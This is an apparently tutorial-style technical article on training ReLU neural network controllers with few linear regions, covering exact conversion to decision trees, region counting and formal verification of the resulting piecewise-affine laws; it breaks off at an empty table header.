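# Training ReLU controllers with few linear regions so that they can be converted exactly

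## ReLU controllers as sets of affine control laws

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads the current state of a machine or process and computes the command to send to it. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) lists chemical plants, robotic arms and power converters among the systems that engineers have controlled this way. Often the network is trained to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimization problem at every step, and replaces that computation with a few layers of multiplication and addition. Even if the original controller has been proven stable, the network trained to copy it comes without such a proof.

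Many of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z), as their only kind of nonlinear unit. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that its domain splits into polyhedra and on each one the command is an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). The domain is the bounded set of states, usually a box, on which the controller has to work. An engineer can rewrite the network exactly as a list of affine laws or a decision tree, then check the pieces one at a time with linear methods. This works only if there are few enough pieces to list, and a training loss that measures only control performance does not penalize extra pieces.

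### State feedback and the ReLU network

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x is a vector that, together with future commands, determines what the plant does next. For a cart on a track, position and velocity are enough. A state-feedback controller is a function π that turns the state into a command, u = π(x). In discrete time, the plant moves to a new state x⁺ that depends on x and u, the controller reads x⁺, and the cycle repeats. Plant and controller together form the closed loop. If the plant is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu for two fixed matrices A and B.

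The simplest useful controller is a single affine law, u = Kx + k, with a gain matrix K and a constant k. Such a law is easy to analyse but cannot even respect the limits of a motor, since far from the target it demands an arbitrarily large command. A ReLU network offers a richer class of laws. Each neuron in its first hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the state variables plus a bias, called the pre-activation z, and outputs max(0, z). Each neuron in the next layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer is a weighted sum without a ReLU. In symbols, with h₀ = x,

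hₗ = max(0, Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ) for l = 1, …, L, and u = W_{L+1}h_L + b_{L+1}.

### Why a fixed activation pattern leaves one affine law

At any given state each neuron is either on (z above 0, so that it outputs z) or off (it outputs 0). The list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern. Suppose we hold the pattern fixed. Every ReLU then multiplies its pre-activation by a known 1 or 0, and nothing nonlinear remains. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, write out the result: if Dₗ is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer l that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the gain of the affine law is

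K = W_{L+1}D_L W_L ⋯ D₁W₁,

and the constant k collects the biases in the same way.

The states that share an activation pattern form a convex polyhedron. A first-layer neuron is on when w·x + b > 0 and off when w·x + b ≤ 0, and both conditions are linear inequalities in x. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the pre-activation of a second-layer neuron is also an affine function of x, so the condition for it being on or off is a linear inequality too. The same argument applies to each later layer. Each neuron therefore contributes one half-space, and the polyhedron is their intersection. A first-layer neuron switches along a straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), but the switching line of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because the neuron's affine function changes there.

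Papers differ on whether a neuron with a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as on or off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, treat it as off. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), which concerns safety certificates rather than controllers, treats it as both. The choice does not affect the controller's output, because the neuron outputs 0 either way and neighbouring affine laws agree on their shared boundary.

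Here, a "linear region" is the set of all states that share one activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of the term in use, which do not give the same count. The largest count includes every pattern that occurs anywhere, even those that hold only along a line or at a point. Leaving out those thin sets gives a smaller count. The smallest count is the number of different affine functions that the network's output follows on sets of full dimension, regardless of activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven activation patterns, five of which hold on sets of full dimension, and three distinct affine functions. A converter that works from the weights finds the five, and reaches a smaller number only if it then merges pieces that have the same control law.

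### A controller with three neurons

A small example makes all this concrete. Let the state be (x₁, x₂), let the domain be the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, write v = 2x₁ + x₂, and take the controller

u = −1 + ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) + 0.05·ReLU(0.3x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.5).

Neurons 1 and 2 have pre-activations v + 1 and v − 1. Together with the constant −1, their contribution to the command is a saturated linear law. When v is at most −1, both neurons are off and the contribution is −1. When v is between −1 and 1, only neuron 1 is on and the contribution is −1 + (v + 1) = v. When v is above 1, both are on and the contribution is −1 + (v + 1) − (v − 1) = 1. Two neurons can have up to four on/off patterns, but here neuron 2 cannot be on while neuron 1 is off, because that would require both v > 1 and v ≤ −1. The other three patterns give three regions, which are parallel strips across the box.

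Neuron 3 switches along the line x₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.83, which enters the box on its left edge at (−1, 0.33) and leaves through the top edge at (0.33, 1). At the first of these points v is about −1.67 and at the second about 1.67, so the line crosses all three strips and cuts each in two. The controller has six regions:

| Strip | Neuron 3 off | Neuron 3 on |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ −1 | u = −1 | u = −0.975 + 0.015x₁ − 0.03x₂ |
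| −1 < v ≤ 1 | u = 2x₁ + x₂ | u = 0.025 + 2.015x₁ + 0.97x₂ |
| v > 1 | u = 1 | u = 1.025 + 0.015x₁ − 0.03x₂ |

All six laws differ, so none can be merged. Neuron 3 doubles the number of pieces but changes the command by only a few per cent. Its pre-activation never exceeds 1.4 on the box, so its term moves the command by at most 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07, while the controller's commands range from −1 to 1.07.

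### Conversion to a decision tree

The controller can be written exactly as a list of regions or as a decision tree. The tree has the advantage that the same procedure finds the regions and organises them for lookup. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) gives the basic construction and proves that the tree and the network produce the same output for every input.

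Each inner node of the tree tests the sign of one neuron's pre-activation, written as an affine function of the state x. The root tests the first neuron of the first layer, and the nodes below it test the rest of that layer in order. The procedure records a neuron's output as zero on the branch where the neuron is off and as the affine expression on the other branch. At the end of the layer, it substitutes the recorded outputs into the weighted sums of the next layer, so that each pre-activation there is also an affine function of x, valid on that branch. After the last hidden neuron, the same substitution in the output layer gives the affine law for the leaf.

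Our example has only one hidden layer, so it does not show the substitution. But we can also write the saturated part with one ReLU inside another, as 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(v + 1)), a form that Schwan and colleagues use for actuator limits. On the branch where the inner neuron is off, the outer pre-activation is the constant 2, so the outer neuron is always on and u = 1 − 2 = −1. On the branch where the inner neuron is on, the outer pre-activation is 2 − (v + 1) = 1 − v, which changes sign at v = 1 and gives the two laws u = v and u = 1. This network has the same three strips as the one in our example.

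Without checks, this construction gives a tree of depth N, where N is the number of neurons, and up to 2ᴺ leaves, many of which no state can reach. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid most of this growth by splitting a node only if both signs of the neuron occur among the states that reach it. They check this with a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. The constraints are the inequalities collected along the path from the root to the node.

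For the three-neuron controller, the root of the tree tests whether 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0. Where this holds, the procedure considers neuron 2 next and finds that the largest value of v − 1 subject to v ≤ −1 and the box is −2. Neuron 2 is therefore never on in this region, so the tree needs neither a node for it nor the impossible branch with its two leaves. Neuron 3 can be on or off in this region, so testing it produces two leaves. On the other side of the root, neuron 2 splits the remaining states at v = 1, and neuron 3 splits each part again. The finished tree has five tests and six leaves, compared with seven and eight in the full tree, and any state reaches its law after two or three tests.

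Chang and colleagues wrote their algorithm for controllers that choose from a finite list of actions by picking the one with the largest output. For these controllers, the tree needs further splits after those for the hidden neurons, to separate states by which output is largest. They show that, for fixed numbers of layers, inputs and outputs, the size of the tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the bound can still be very large for a deep network with many state variables.

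### Stable and unstable neurons

The pruning step, like most methods for training controllers with few linear regions, distinguishes between stable and unstable neurons. A neuron is stable over a set of states if it is on throughout the set or off throughout it, and unstable if it is on for some states and off for others. This is unrelated to closed-loop stability. Whether a neuron is stable depends on the set. Neuron 2 of the example is unstable over the whole box but stable over the strip v ≤ −1, so the tree has no node for it there.

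For a first-layer neuron on the box of the example, checking stability takes one line of arithmetic. As x ranges over the box, w·x takes every value from −(|w₁| + |w₂|) to |w₁| + |w₂|, with the extremes at corners, so the pre-activation ranges over b ± (|w₁| + |w₂|). This interval avoids a change of sign exactly when

|b| ≥ |w₁| + |w₂|.

If |b| equals the weight sum, the pre-activation reaches zero only on the edge of the box, where on and off give the same output. Neurons 1 and 2 have |b| = 1 and a weight sum of 3, and neuron 3 has |b| = 0.5 and a weight sum of 0.9, so all three are unstable. If training raised the bias of neuron 3 from 0.5 to 0.9, the neuron would always be on. Its term would then be affine over the whole box, and the controller would have three regions again.

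In deeper layers, the inputs of a neuron depend on each other, so the exact range is harder to find. Interval arithmetic takes little compute. It passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network as if the neurons varied independently. The resulting bounds always contain the true range but can be loose. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1). On the box, the first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives the range −2 to 4. The true range is 0 to 2, so the neuron is stable, but the interval bounds are too loose to show it.

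If every neuron is stable over the whole domain, only one activation pattern occurs (boundary cases aside), and the controller is a single affine law. Conversion is then trivial, but the network was unnecessary, because u = Kx + k would have been enough. A controller that saturates, or that responds more strongly on one side of the target than on the other, needs some unstable neurons. The aim is therefore to keep only the unstable neurons that improve the controller.

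A controller with unstable neurons can still compute a linear law. For example, ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) equals v everywhere, although both neurons switch at v = 0. Stargalla and colleagues show that such cancellation is easy to detect in networks with one hidden layer, by grouping the neurons that switch along the same hyperplane and comparing their weights.

### What verification does with the pieces

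With a linear plant, each region of the controller gives the closed loop one affine law of motion, x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Bk, and the law changes when the state crosses into another region. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) starts from this description. A common check is whether a set of states is forward invariant, meaning that the closed loop never leaves the set once inside. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) reduces this check to linear programs when the set is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron). For each region and each face of the set, one linear program finds the state in the region whose successor goes furthest towards or past that face. If no successor passes any face, the set is invariant.

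The affine laws can be used to check whether the box is invariant when the three-neuron controller drives the example plant x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.8x₂ − 0.1u. In the region of the middle strip where neuron 3 is on, substituting the law from the table gives x₂⁺ = −0.2015x₁ + 0.703x₂ − 0.0025. A linear program finds that the maximum of x₂⁺ over this region is about 0.59, at the corner (0.07, 0.87), so the bound x₂⁺ ≤ 1 holds there. Checking four faces in six regions takes 24 linear programs, and all of them pass, so the box is invariant. Without neuron 3, the check would take 12.

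The number of regions determines the computation time because the individual programs stay small. For a network with one hidden layer, each program has as many variables as the plant has states, and at most one constraint per neuron besides those that bound the domain. The total time is roughly the time for one program times the number of faces times the number of regions. Only the number of regions can grow exponentially, in principle reaching 2 to the number of neurons. Refuting a property can take much less time than proving it, since one region that violates it is enough. Ferlez and Shoukry saw this in tests on randomly generated controllers of a special lattice form with two state variables. Invariance checks generally ran faster than checks of a single bound on the output, although they involved more constraints, because the sets were not invariant and the tool could stop at the first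 counterexample.

The number of regions matters more for properties that span several time steps. A trajectory may visit a different region at every step, so an exact analysis over ten steps may have to consider up to 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) sequences of regions in the example, or 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) without neuron 3. Most of these sequences will be impossible, but the verifier still has to rule them out. Region-by-region checks can also prove stability. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) applies one to Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that must decrease along every trajectory. If the plant is nonlinear, the controller is still affine on each region but the closed loop is not, so a linear program alone no longer gives an exact answer.

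There is an established alternative that never lists the regions. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Schwan and colleagues encode a ReLU controller in this form with one such variable β per neuron. For neuron 3, whose pre-activation z lies between −0.4 and 1.4 on the box, the output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + 0.4(1 − β), h ≤ 1.4β.

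Setting β = 1 forces h = z, and setting β = 0 forces h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The solver then searches for the worst case over states and patterns together. It lets undecided variables take values between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program for a bound, and discards groups of patterns when the bound shows that none of them can give the worst case. Schwan and colleagues use this method to find the largest gap between a network and a trusted baseline controller. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) uses a similar encoding to compute the set of commands a network can issue from a given set of states.

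An MILP verifier can therefore handle controllers with far too many regions to write down, although in the worst case the number of combinations it must check doubles with every unstable neuron. A stable neuron adds almost no work if the bounds are tight enough to show its fixed sign, because β is then known in advance.

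## Counting a controller's linear regions and setting a limit

Converting a controller to a decision tree requires a list of its linear regions, which an MILP verifier does not need, so an engineer who plans to convert has to know how many regions to expect. Before training, the engineer can get an upper bound from the shape of the network. After training, an algorithm can count the regions exactly or find a lower bound.

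### The bound for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each neuron switches along one hyperplane, so the question is into how many pieces k hyperplanes can cut a space of n dimensions. Call the largest possible number R(k, n). Suppose k − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add one more. The new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, which the others cut into at most R(k − 1, n − 1) pieces, and each of these pieces splits one existing region in two. Hence

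R(k, n) = R(k − 1, n) + R(k − 1, n − 1).

Starting from a single region when k = 0 or n = 0, this gives

R(k, n) = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of k. For a controller, n is the number of state variables and k the number of neurons that are unstable over the domain. The hyperplane of a stable neuron does not cut the domain, so it adds nothing.

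With four state variables, 8 unstable neurons give at most 163 regions and 32 give at most 41,449. Quadrupling the neurons multiplies the bound by about 254 because the sum grows roughly like kⁿ/n! for large k. The number of state variables matters even more. With 17 state variables, the bound for 32 neurons is about 3.0 billion, out of the 4.3 billion on/off patterns that 32 independent neurons could have.

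Over an unbounded state space, a typical network reaches the bound. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small networks (not controllers) to separate three clusters of random points and listed every region. All their one-layer networks with four inputs and eight neurons had exactly 163 regions, which is the bound. A controller falls below the bound when some of its hyperplanes are parallel or meet only outside the domain. The three-neuron example has a bound of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 but only six regions, because neurons 1 and 2 switch along parallel lines. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, show a classifier with two inputs and 20 neurons that has 91 regions on its square domain, compared with a bound of 211.

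### Several layers

Inside one region of the first layer, the k₂ neurons of the second layer also switch along hyperplanes, so they cut that region into at most R(k₂, n) parts. Repeating the argument for each layer gives the bound

R(k₁, n) · R(k₂, n) ⋯ R(k_L, n).

This product is safe but very loose, since it assumes that every neuron of a layer cuts every region of the layers before it. The measurements by Gaines and Bi on their cluster networks with four inputs show how loose:

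| Hidden layers | Product bound | Regions found (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 neurons | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 × 8 | 26,569 | 2,245 |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 448 |
| 2 × 16 | 6,335,289 | 42,243 |
| 4 × 8 | about 706 million | 35,767 |

The networks in the last two rows both have 32 neurons, and both counts are close to 41,449, the most regions a single layer of 32 could have. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average amount of computation using a result by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, that the expected number of regions of a randomly weighted network grows like mⁿ/n! for m neurons in total and n inputs. For 32 neurons and four inputs that is about 43,700, which is also close to the counts. The one-layer formula, applied to the total number of neurons, is therefore a reasonable estimate for a deeper network, but it is not an upper bound, since the mean of 42,243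 exceeds it.

On a bounded domain, the count can be far below the product bound. Yarbrough and colleagues found 734 regions in a reinforcement learning network for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons. The product bound for a network of that shape is about 2.6 × 10¹⁹. Another reinforcement learning network they tested, also with eight inputs but two layers of 256 neurons, had 6,370,164 regions. These counts hold only for each benchmark's domain, and the same network could have many more regions on a larger one.

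### Three ways to count

The quickest method feeds many states through the network, with one evaluation per state, and counts the distinct activation patterns. Every pattern counted occurs at some state, so the count is a lower bound on the number of regions, apart from patterns that occur only on a boundary. The probability that m random samples all miss a region filling a share p of the domain is (1 − p)ᵐ. In the three-neuron controller, the region where v > 1 and neuron 3 is off is a triangle with 1/180 of the area of the box, and 100 samples miss it with a probability of 57%. For a thousand samples the probability is below 1%, but in a controller with 40,000 regions the average region fills only 1/40,000 of the domain. Sampling can therefore prove that a controller is over the limit, but not that it is under it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, lists several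 variants, including one that uses only the inputs in a dataset.

An exact count needs a search that cannot skip a region. Xu and colleagues walk from each polyhedron to its neighbours:

1. Take any state in the domain, compute its activation pattern and write down the inequalities that define its region.
2. For each neuron, reverse its inequality and solve a linear program to find out whether any state in the domain satisfies the new set.
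3. If one does, the reversed pattern is a neighbouring region. Put it in a queue unless the search has met it before.
4. Take the next region from the queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

For a deeper network, the search goes through the regions of the first layer and, inside each one, the smaller regions that the next layer creates. Before searching part of the domain, it tests each neuron and excludes those whose hyperplanes do not cross that part. Xu and colleagues prove that the search finds every region in a convex domain.

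The walk needs up to one linear program per unstable neuron per region, or up to 1.3 million programs for 41,449 regions and 32 neurons. Most find no neighbour. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most 2n neighbours, however wide or deep the network is. With four state variables, this means that on average at most 8 of the 32 programs per region find a neighbour. Hyperlyve, the tool by Yarbrough and colleagues, takes advantage of this by computing the faces of each region directly and sharing the work among processor cores. On a network from the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system, with five inputs and 39,835 regions, it took 8 seconds on a 64-core machine, while two earlier tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. It listed the 6.4 million regions of the larger reinforcement learning network in under 16 minutes, while both earlier tools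 exceeded the one-hour limit.

When the walk fails, it is usually because it does not finish. Gaines and Bi stopped theirs after 8 million regions on two networks with 128 neurons, one with eight inputs and one with ten. Rounding errors can also make the count wrong. One layer of 16 neurons with five inputs should have 6,885 regions, but Gaines and Bi's searches found 6,884.87 on average, so a few of them must have missed one. Yarbrough and colleagues report that one of the earlier tools returns wrong results for networks in which many hyperplanes pass through the same point. This matters for controllers whose first layer has no biases, because all of that layer's hyperplanes meet at the origin.

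The third method counts how often the activation pattern changes along closed-loop trajectories. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) connects successive states by straight segments. Along a segment, each first-layer neuron switches at most once, at a point found by simple arithmetic. These points divide the segment into pieces on which the second-layer pre-activations are affine, so the same calculation can be repeated on each piece, layer by layer. The count along the segments is exact and needs no linear programs. However, it doesn't cover states that no recorded trajectory passes near, which a verifier must also cover. It also includes regions that a segment crosses between two time steps, where the controller never computes a command.

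### What makes exact counting hard

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions is #P-hard for a network with a single hidden layer, under all six of their definitions of a region. Computer scientists do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions rather than finding one. The proof uses the problem of counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement, which is known to be hard. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with one neuron per hyperplane, orient the neurons so that all of them are on at some common point, and set every output weight to 1. Each cell then has a different affine law, so all six definitions give the same count, and a fast algorithm for counting regions would also count cells quickly.

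Stargalla and colleagues show that a polynomial-time test can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region, but that the same problem is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions in these deeper networks to within an exponential factor.

These results concern families of networks whose number of inputs may grow. For a fixed number of state variables and layers, the bounds above are polynomials in the width, and the walk solves a polynomial number of linear programs. The regions of a small network that controls a plant with three or four states can therefore be counted exactly, but this is generally not possible for a plant with 17 states.

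### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

The number of activation patterns determines how much computation the walk and a conversion from the weights require. Papers may report any of three related numbers. In the last column, the visited regions come from a single run of the example plant starting at the corner (1, 1).

| Quantity | Relation to activation patterns | Three-neuron controller |
|---|---|---|
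| Activation patterns in the domain | – | 6 |
| Distinct affine laws | At most as many | 6 |
| Leaves of the decision tree | As many, if the converter removes every infeasible branch and adds no further splits | 6 |
| Regions the closed loop visits | At most as many | 2 |

In that run, the state stays in the strip v > 1 for seven steps, enters the middle strip at the eighth and remains there. Neuron 3 is on throughout. Counting from this run alone would give two regions and one change of pattern, but the safety check would still have to cover six regions.

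The number of distinct laws is the right count for someone who wants to store or read the controller, but merging regions with equal laws does not reduce the computation needed to enumerate them. The merged regions may form a nonconvex set, which a linear program still has to treat in several parts. If a controller chooses from a finite list of actions, the extra splits in its tree add leaves but no activation patterns.

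### Ordinary training as a baseline

A penalty on regions is useful only if ordinary training produces too many. Cohan and colleagues give the most direct evidence on controllers. They trained policies for four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers, and trained each policy for 2 million time steps, with five random seeds per shape.

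For a trajectory τ, they counted the changes of activation pattern R_T(τ) and divided by the number of neurons N and by the length L(τ) of the trajectory in the input space:

ρ(τ) = R_T(τ) / (N · L(τ)).

The researchers expected the density of linear regions to rise in the states the policy visits most, since smaller regions allow finer control. To test this, they measured the density in earlier versions of the network along a trajectory of the fully trained policy. On HalfCheetah, it rose gradually by about 50% over training. Densities for the different network shapes agreed to within about 30%, and deeper networks had slightly higher densities.

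Along the trajectories that the policy itself produced at each stage, however, the density fell towards the value on the final trajectory. The number of pattern changes grew from near zero to a plateau, but the trajectories also became longer as the simulated robot learned to move. Trajectories with random actions had densities in the same range, and these decreased slightly during training. Cohan and colleagues conclude that a policy becomes capable mainly by adjusting its existing pieces rather than by adding many new ones along its path.

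Further tests gave mostly similar results. Policies trained with SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, began with much higher densities, which dropped and then rose as with PPO. On LunarLander, which has no repeating gait, the density along the final trajectory again rose gradually. But networks trained to imitate the HalfCheetah policies from 500 recorded episodes showed no general increase in density, and they had much lower densities and far fewer pattern changes than the PPO policies. They also started from a different weight initialization, so imitation alone may not explain the difference. The result is still relevant to controllers that copy a slower optimizing controller.

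A 50% rise along one path does not mean 50% more regions in the domain. If the boundaries became 50% denser in every direction, a four-dimensional box would hold about 1.5⁴, or five, times as many regions. The slight fall along random-action trajectories is evidence against such a general rise, but Cohan and colleagues did not count regions in a volume, which would hardly have been possible in the 17 input dimensions of HalfCheetah. As a baseline, their results suggest that PPO keeps the density of regions within a small factor of its initial value. If so, the number of neurons largely determines the number of regions, and an engineer who wants fewer regions must use a smaller network or change the training.

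### From a time budget to a limit

If T is the time available for one conversion and check, and c the time per region, the limit is R_max = T/c. For a linear plant, a one-layer controller and a check that a box is invariant, we can estimate c by counting linear programs. The walk needs up to k per region and the check needs 2n, one for each face of the box. With a time t per program, the number of unstable neurons has to satisfy

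R(k, n) · (k + 2n) · t ≤ T.

Suppose n = 4 and t is one millisecond, a placeholder for the time measured on the solver in use. One hour then allows 37 unstable neurons and up to 74,519 regions. If the hour has to cover 20 candidate controllers, each gets three minutes, and the limit drops to 20 unstable neurons and up to 6,196 regions. Cutting the time by a factor of 20 reduces the neuron limit by less than half because the number of regions grows steeply with k.

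The time per region varies greatly with the property and the plant. In stability proofs by Yarbrough and colleagues, a run on the three-state Lorenz system took 43 seconds for 10,868 regions, or 4 milliseconds each. A run on a four-state robot arm took 3,194 seconds for 3,010 regions, or about a second each. These times are only a rough guide, because the regions belong to Lyapunov functions, not controllers, and the times appear to include rounds of retraining. At one second per region, an hour is enough for 3,600 regions. A one-layer controller with four states is guaranteed to stay within that limit only if it has at most 17 unstable neurons. If a check over three steps must examine every sequence of regions at 40 milliseconds each, an hour is enough for 90,000 sequences, and the limit drops to 44 regions.

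A cap on neurons guarantees the limit before training but may be stricter than necessary, since a larger network can end up with many stable neurons. Alternatively, the engineer can cap the number of regions directly and test the trained network. The first test is sampling, which takes little computation and is enough to reject the controller if it finds more than R_max patterns. Otherwise, the neighbour walk follows. It can stop as soon as it reaches region number R_max + 1, so a controller far over the limit never needs a full count.

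## Choosing a network form that limits the number of regions

An engineer who has a limit on the number of regions can choose a network that stays within it whatever weights training produces. The simplest choice is an ordinary ReLU network with very few neurons. In other forms, the number of affine laws is a setting that the engineer picks by hand or calculates from the control problem. None of these networks needs an extra term in the training loss, but the restriction applies from the first training step, before anyone knows which pieces the controller will need.

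### Small policies as oblique trees

Reinforcement learning can train a very small controller with the help of a much larger network. Actor-critic algorithms train two networks together. The actor computes the command, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the actor's weights. After training, only the actor runs on the machine, so Orfanos and Lelis gave the critic two hidden layers of 256 neurons and the actor six neurons, and converted only the actor.

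Six neurons have at most 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns, so the tree has at most 64 leaves, regardless of the number of state variables. It is an oblique decision tree, meaning each test compares a weighted sum of all state variables with a threshold, whereas an axis-aligned tree tests one variable at a time.

The proof that the tree and network agree uses induction over the layers. If the recorded expressions match one layer's outputs, the substitution makes them match the next layer's too. The theorem covers fully connected networks with one output. Orfanos and Lelis extend the construction to several outputs and to leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative pre-activation z by a small constant a, so the "off" branch records a·z instead of zero.

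The smallest example policy has one hidden neuron and solves Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The tree has one test and two affine laws, which simplify to accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. The original scores 92.8 and the simplified version 92.2, and a score of 90 counts as solved.

The main tests used eight simulated control tasks and 3 or 4 million training steps per run. The comparison methods include π-PRL, which trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, and LM-VIPER, which fits an axis-aligned tree with linear leaves to a trained neural policy. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over three runs, or five for the six-neuron policies.

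| Task | LM-VIPER | π-PRL | Six neurons | 32 neurons, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.2 ± 0.1 | −5.1 ± 0.1 | −4.8 ± 0.3 | −3.7 ± 0.1 |
| Walker2D | 4,600 ± 318 | 5,178 ± 16 | 4,797 ± 446 | 5,238 ± 385 |
| Hopper | 2,052 ± 186 | 3,535 ± 23 | 3,715 ± 62 | 3,749 ± 61 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,485 ± 1,273 | 10,773 ± 60 | 7,741 ± 411 | 11,428 ± 70 |
| Ant | 4,505 ± 24 | 5,680 ± 844 | 4,263 ± 639 | 5,665 ± 241 |
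| Swimmer | 362 ± 1 | 340 ± 31 | 366 ± 1 | 271 ± 75 |
| BipedalWalker | 301 ± 7 | 274 ± 18 | 297 ± 14 | 301 ± 14 |
| Pendulum | −225 ± 31 | −145 ± 3 | −137 ± 1 | −142 ± 1 |

The six-neuron policies have a higher average return than π-PRL on five of the eight tasks. Orfanos and Lelis report six tasks, but π-PRL is ahead on Walker2D in their own figures. The drop in return from using six neurons instead of 32 depends heavily on the task. It is less than 1% on Hopper and about a third on HalfCheetah.

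The π-PRL tree is also six levels deep and scores 10,773 on HalfCheetah, so the number of pieces alone does not explain the loss of performance there. One likely reason is that a tree trained directly can have an unrelated control law in each leaf. In a network with one hidden layer of six neurons, every leaf's gain matrix is a sum of contributions from the same six neurons, and the command is constant where all six are off. However, π-PRL evaluates every branch during training, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with depth, while the computation needed to train the network grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

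Orfanos and Lelis converted the 32-neuron policies only partially, because on a task like HalfCheetah, 32 neurons can produce far too many regions to list. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and kept only the branches it used, between about 200 and 5,000 depending on the task. The pruned tree matches the network on those branches, but it no longer has the network's control law for states whose activation patterns never came up in those episodes. A proof about the pruned tree is therefore not a proof about the network, although an engineer could verify the tree and deploy it in place of the network.

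Even the six-neuron policies are not all piecewise affine. On the six tasks where Orfanos and Lelis trained with SAC, they passed the commands through a hyperbolic tangent to keep them in range. The tests in the tree remain linear, but the leaves become nonlinear, so the linear programs for checking a region no longer apply directly. On Swimmer and BipedalWalker, they used PPO without the hyperbolic tangent. An engineer who needs hard limits on the command can also build those limits from ReLUs, which adds a few more regions.

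### Affine laws on a fixed grid

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, fix the pieces before training. They divide the state space into equal boxes and train a network that assigns one affine law to each box. The command is computed in three steps:

1. A rounding layer replaces each state variable xᵢ by the lower and upper edges of its grid interval. If the variable's range starts at Lᵢ and the intervals have width dᵢ, the edges are lᵢ = Lᵢ + ⌊(xᵢ − Lᵢ)/dᵢ⌋·dᵢ and lᵢ + dᵢ.
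2. A fully connected network reads only these edges and outputs a constant b and gains c₁, …, cₙ for each command.
3. The controller applies these coefficients to the actual state: u = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.

All states in a box have the same edges and therefore the same coefficients, so the number of pieces equals the number of boxes, regardless of the number of hidden neurons or their activation function. To extract the controller after training, Tian and colleagues evaluate the network at one state per box, which takes less than 0.05 seconds and requires no neighbour walk or tree. The extracted controller is a table of affine laws, and the network is used only so that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the table by gradient descent.

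Because of the rounding, the controller as a whole is not a ReLU network, and its command can jump at the edge of a box. In one example with two state variables and four boxes, the trained laws on either side of x₁ = 0 (for x₂ ≥ 0) are

u = −0.204 − 1.801x₁ − 1.868x₂ and u = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂.

The command jumps by 0.09 when the state crosses the boundary at x₂ = 0, and by 0.24 when it crosses near x₂ = 2, where the command is about −4. Tian and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the measured state to test whether such jumps make the controller fragile. Its returns fell at about the same rate as those of conventional networks.

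Training uses DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, and keeps the weights into the rounding layer fixed. Tian and colleagues began with a single box and refined the grid until the controller reached a preset reward. They compared the result with an earlier method that assigns a constant command to each box. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear benchmark systems, CartPole is a pole balanced on a cart, and QUAD is a quadrotor.

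| Task | State variables | Boxes with affine laws | Boxes with constant commands | Extra training time over a conventional network | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
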